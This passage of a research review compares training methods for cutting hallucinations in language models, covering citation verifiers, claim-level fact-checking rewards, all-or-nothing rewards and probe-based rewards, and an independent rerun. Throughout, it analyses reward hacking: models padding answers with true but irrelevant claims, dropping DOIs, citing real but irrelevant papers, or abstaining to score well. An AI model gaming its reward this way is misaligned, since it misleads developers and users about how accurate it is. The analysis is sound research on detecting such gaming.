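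The team also doesn't report how many claims M3 makes per answer, so it's unclear how padding or saying less affected the results. M3's HealthBench score dropped only slightly, which suggests that it didn't omit much that doctors wanted. The test counts invented references as hallucinations but doesn't measure them separately.

### Honest errors

The Baichuan team also used "knowledge probes" to compare M3's claims with the knowledge stored in the model. They call a false claim an "honest error" if it matches a false belief in the model. A false claim that contradicts correct stored knowledge is a different problem, because the model already had the right information.

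After training with the fact-checker, the share of refuted claims that were honest errors rose to 44.9%. That is less than half, although the team concludes that the remaining hallucinations are predominantly honest errors. The other refuted claims conflict at least partly with what the model has stored, so this kind of training could still help.

Even so, the rise in the share suggests that the reward mainly removed claims that contradicted the model's own knowledge. The team accepts that the model did not learn new facts from it. Honest errors now make up about 1.1% of M3's claims, and they will be harder to remove because the model's internal activity shows little sign of them.

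### Training a model to cite papers that exist

Baichuan's verifier judges claims of every kind, whereas Goyal's *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models* rewards a model only for citing medical papers that exist. It is a student project from a Stanford course, with one training run per setting and 40 test questions. The results are therefore preliminary, but few other experiments have trained directly against a reference lookup.

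Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,479 questions about COVID-19. The verifier looks up each reference in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two large registers of academic work, and compares the title, authors, journal and year. In a trial on 47 references, it accepted no invented ones and rejected about 8% of the real ones. At most 12 of the 47 were invented, though, so it could still accept over 20% of invented references in general.

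The model answered each test question four times.

| | Before training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| References that failed the lookup | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Real references per answer | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Failed references per answer | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Answers in the lowest reward group, with every reference invented | 39% | 28% |
| References that include a DOI | 54% | 14% |

The share of references that failed the lookup fell by 8.8 percentage points, mostly because the model added real references. Each answer still contains about six failed references. The number of failed references for each real one dropped from 5.9 to 3.3, which is an improvement but leaves the model unusable for medical work. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training did better, with a failure rate of 68.5%.

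Goyal also picked the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions, which makes the result look better than it is. By the end of training, the rate had risen again to 79.7%.

The fall in DOIs makes the results harder to interpret. The verifier tries the DOI first and appears to reject the reference if the DOI leads to a different paper. Some references that failed before training may therefore have been real papers with the wrong DOI. Leaving out the DOI would get such references accepted without any change in the model's knowledge. It also removes a false link, but readers lose the quickest way to check the reference.

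The trained model also cites famous sources more often. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. This often helps, since a well-known paper is easier to recall correctly. On a question about irritable bowel syndrome, real references rose from two of eight to five of nine, including a review in that journal.

However, when asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model cited well-known papers about cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, whereas the untrained model had cited a study of liver enzymes. The verifier does not check relevance, and Goyal did not count how often the trained model cited irrelevant papers. Fabrication therefore fell as measured by the verifier, but at least some errors shifted from fabricated papers to real but irrelevant ones.

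Goyal argues that the gains are not reward hacking, partly because answers with a positive reward cited far fewer references than other answers before training, but as many after it. However, of 160 answers each time, only three had a positive reward before training and four after. The better evidence is that the reward rose on 30 of the 40 questions.

### Why the model kept citing

Goyal's reward gives 1 for each real reference and −2 for each invented one, and divides the total by the number of references. It also subtracts up to 0.1 for sentences without a citation. An answer with no references gets −1. If v is the share of references that are real, the reward is roughly:

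v − 2(1 − v) = 3v − 2

The average reward is above −1, the score for citing nothing, only if more than a third of the references are real. Before training, 14.5% were real, giving an average reward of −1.56. At the best checkpoint, 23.3% were real, giving −1.31. At both rates, the model would have scored higher by citing nothing, although Goyal says the −1 score prevents it from avoiding penalties that way.

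The model probably kept citing because GRPO can reinforce only the answers a model produces, and this one gave about seven references at a time. If one answer in 200 had no references, only 2% of the groups of four answers would contain one. Training also started from a post-trained model, and Naboulsi found that such models readily supply citations on request.

The model also had no gradual incentive to stop citing references. The reward depends on the share of references that are real, not on their number, so cutting the list from seven to three gains nothing unless the model drops the invented ones. The reward jumps only when the model cites nothing. With a longer run or more answers sampled per question, the model might have learned to do that, much as the models trained to abstain sometimes stopped answering altogether.

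Whether citing nothing would be a failure depends on the use. An answer with no references may well be safer for a patient than one with six invented ones. The developer could prevent this by lowering the score for citing nothing to −2, but then, setting aside the small deduction for uncited sentences, the model would never lose more points by inventing a reference than by leaving it out. A better solution is to give the model a way to find real papers.

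### Rewards tied to supplied evidence

*EvidenceRL* (2026) trains models for heart diagnosis and legal reasoning by rewarding answers that agree with the evidence in the prompt. It reports fewer hallucinations and fewer lucky guesses, with no loss in task performance. But it uses automated measures to judge answers in both training and evaluation, so it doesn't show whether training replaced some errors with others that those measures miss. It also assumes the supplied evidence is correct.

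A developer could go further and allow a model to cite only documents that a search has returned. A program could enforce this rule exactly, which would almost eliminate invented references. The model would still give false descriptions of real documents, as GPT-5.2 did in the HalluHard tests when it could search.

### True claims that don't answer the question

The same relevance problem affects long answers without references. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a fact-checker called VeriScore, which extracts checkable claims and searches Google for evidence. The original version took about two minutes per answer, which they cut to under five seconds by running many of the steps in parallel.

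Their reward has three parts. If F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims, it is:

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. Adding 1 to T also discourages very short answers, since one true claim alone earns 0.5 and nine true claims earn 0.9.

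In an early experiment, researchers asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney about whom few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The fact-checker would score this answer highly. To measure the effect, the researchers trained versions of the model with different parts of the reward and tested them on six sets of prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than the original model's.

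| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the best factual scores gave the least useful answers. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues looked at these answers, they found more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the judge's preference to the reward fixed most of this and lowered accuracy by less than two points compared with the accuracy-only version. They chose that reward for their main model.

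These results also show a weakness in counting hallucinations per correct claim, the test described earlier for distinguishing reduction from shift. The padded version has 27 unsupported claims for every 100 supported ones, compared with 37 for the main model. Since the padded version scores better on this measure too, the count of correct claims should include only those that help answer the question.

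On a stricter test, the main model's answers contain about half as many unsupported claims as before and more supported ones, and GPT-4o rates them at least as useful. The final test used different models for fact-checking and judging than training did, but the same checking method. No people checked the results.

Other researchers have tried to prevent padding through the reward itself. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives 1 for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, correct or not. If the penalty is 0.3, adding a claim raises the expected reward only when the claim has more than a 30% chance of being right. This discourages doubtful claims, but a safe, trivial one still adds 0.7.

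*G-CARL* (2026), a method for explaining medical reports to patients, addresses relevance directly. Its verifier gives two verdicts on each claim, so that it can accept ordinary medical knowledge missing from its sources and still discourage true but irrelevant remarks. The reward is the harmonic mean of the share of valid claims and their coverage, so it is low if either is low. For example, 90% validity and 30% coverage give a reward of 45%. The reward therefore discourages both padding and saying less, provided the verifier judges relevance correctly.

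### An all-or-nothing reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) score the answer as a whole instead of counting claims. Their verifier compares the answer with web pages collected in advance and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Adding true but irrelevant claims can't make up for a false one, and each extra claim is another chance to lose the whole reward.

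They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and compared this reward with one based on VeriScore, which seems to have used the share of supported claims without the relevance term.

| | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Unsupported claims on a wider set of topics | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
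| Average over ten tests of other skills | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The ten tests include AlpacaEval and tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following. The all-or-nothing reward left the average score almost unchanged, partly because the researchers stopped training if any test score dropped by more than 10%.

The biographies became much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer unsupported claims per biography and almost as many supported ones. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model can say less without leaving out much correct information.

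The training reward penalises contradictions but not missing support, so an invented award or court case that none of the web pages mentions would still earn full reward. The test was stricter and counted any unsupported claim as a hallucination. The hallucination rate on the test also fell, so the model did not simply replace contradicted claims with ones that nobody could check. The researchers did not count invented sources separately.

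On short questions, the improvement came from abstention. The next table shows results on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

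When the researchers told the trained model to guess, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so it had not lost its knowledge. On PopQA, it gave up about two right answers per 100 questions to avoid 44 wrong ones.

This result is better than expected from the reward alone. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a right answer, and the model would maximize its expected reward by abstaining whenever it is less than certain. The penalty for drifting too far from the reference copy prevents this. When the researchers weakened that penalty in one experiment, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty solved the problem. A developer who uses this reward therefore has to tune the drift penalty carefully, since nothing else stops the model from saying less.

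### A reward read from inside the model

Searching for evidence on every claim is expensive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire replaced most of these searches with probes of the model's internal activity. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check claims made by Google's Gemma 3 12B, then trained the probes to predict Gemini's verdicts.

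One probe finds claims in the model's output, and a second estimates whether each is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores form the main part of the training reward. The researchers estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything.

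The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training can't raise the reward by changing the internal activity they measure. The model could still learn to write text that the probes misclassify, but Gemini's verdicts on the corrections became more favorable during training, which suggests that this was not a serious problem here.

The paper reports a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but this is for the whole system and not the trained model alone.

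| Source of the reduction | Share of the original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less without help | 10% |
| Corrections in the text prevent later hallucinations | 35% |
| Retractions and corrections resolve hallucinations directly | 13% |

The largest part of the 58% reduction comes from inserting corrections while the model is still writing, which makes further errors less likely. Much of this effect doesn't require training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, reports a 24.9% reduction from the same effect when the untrained model writes its own corrections. The 58% figure also depends on generating 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and choosing the best.

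The 10% reduction is small, but the model achieved it while saying about as much as before. Without the corrections, the trained model makes 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. The paper doesn't give the number of correct claims, but the steady total and lower hallucination rate imply that it rose slightly. Scores on standard tests of other skills changed little, with the largest drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on a test of general knowledge.

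The probes catch only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrects 22% of those, properly retracts 36%, and leaves 42% unresolved. A retraction withdraws a false claim without supplying the true one, so it is closer to abstaining than to answering correctly.

Gemini also graded the final test, with the same tools and prompts it used on the probes' training data. The researchers checked samples by hand, but a kind of error that Gemini consistently misses would be neither penalized in training nor counted in the test. The reported reduction is an average over prompts on law, medicine, citations and other topics, so it doesn't show whether the model invents fewer sources.

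### An independent rerun

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) treats the VeriScore reward and the all-or-nothing reward as representative methods for long answers. Only the VeriScore reward has been tested independently. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods, including the VeriScore method by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and ran the same tests on each. Almost none of the methods significantly improved on the original model.

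In the original experiment's setting, the rerun raised the supported share of claims in biographies from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. The rerun used only a tenth of the published training and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so it does not refute the VeriScore results. A longer run might have produced a larger gain.

Results for another method, FAITH, show how misleading accuracy alone can be. The model trained with FAITH learned from short questions, and it answered requests for biographies with a sentence or less. Of its claims, 37.4% were supported, the highest share of any model in the test, compared with 35.1% for the original model. But it averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12.0 for the original.

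Amatya and colleagues also checked for padding with true but irrelevant claims. They found that such claims raise the VeriScore reward and that 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained at least one, which they describe as reward hacking. However, the share was similar or higher, up to 46%, for the other methods that gave long answers. The original model averaged 1.4 true but irrelevant claims per biography, and the retrained model averaged 1.1. The reward favors padding, but this short training run gives no sign that the model learned to pad more.

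Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand to test VeriScore. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Published rates based on VeriScore therefore probably overstate hallucination, and a model trained with it as the reward loses reward for many true claims that are hard to find evidence for.

The most worrying result is that wrong answers increased on short factual questions, which the VeriScore reward does not cover. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, after the model was retrained with the method by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, wrong answers rose from 15% to 53% and right answers only from 3% to 5%, while abstentions fell from 81% to 41%. The reward may not have caused this, since the method begins with supervised fine-tuning and accuracy on these questions barely changed after that stage. But the published tests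 of the method used only long answers, so they could not have detected the increase.
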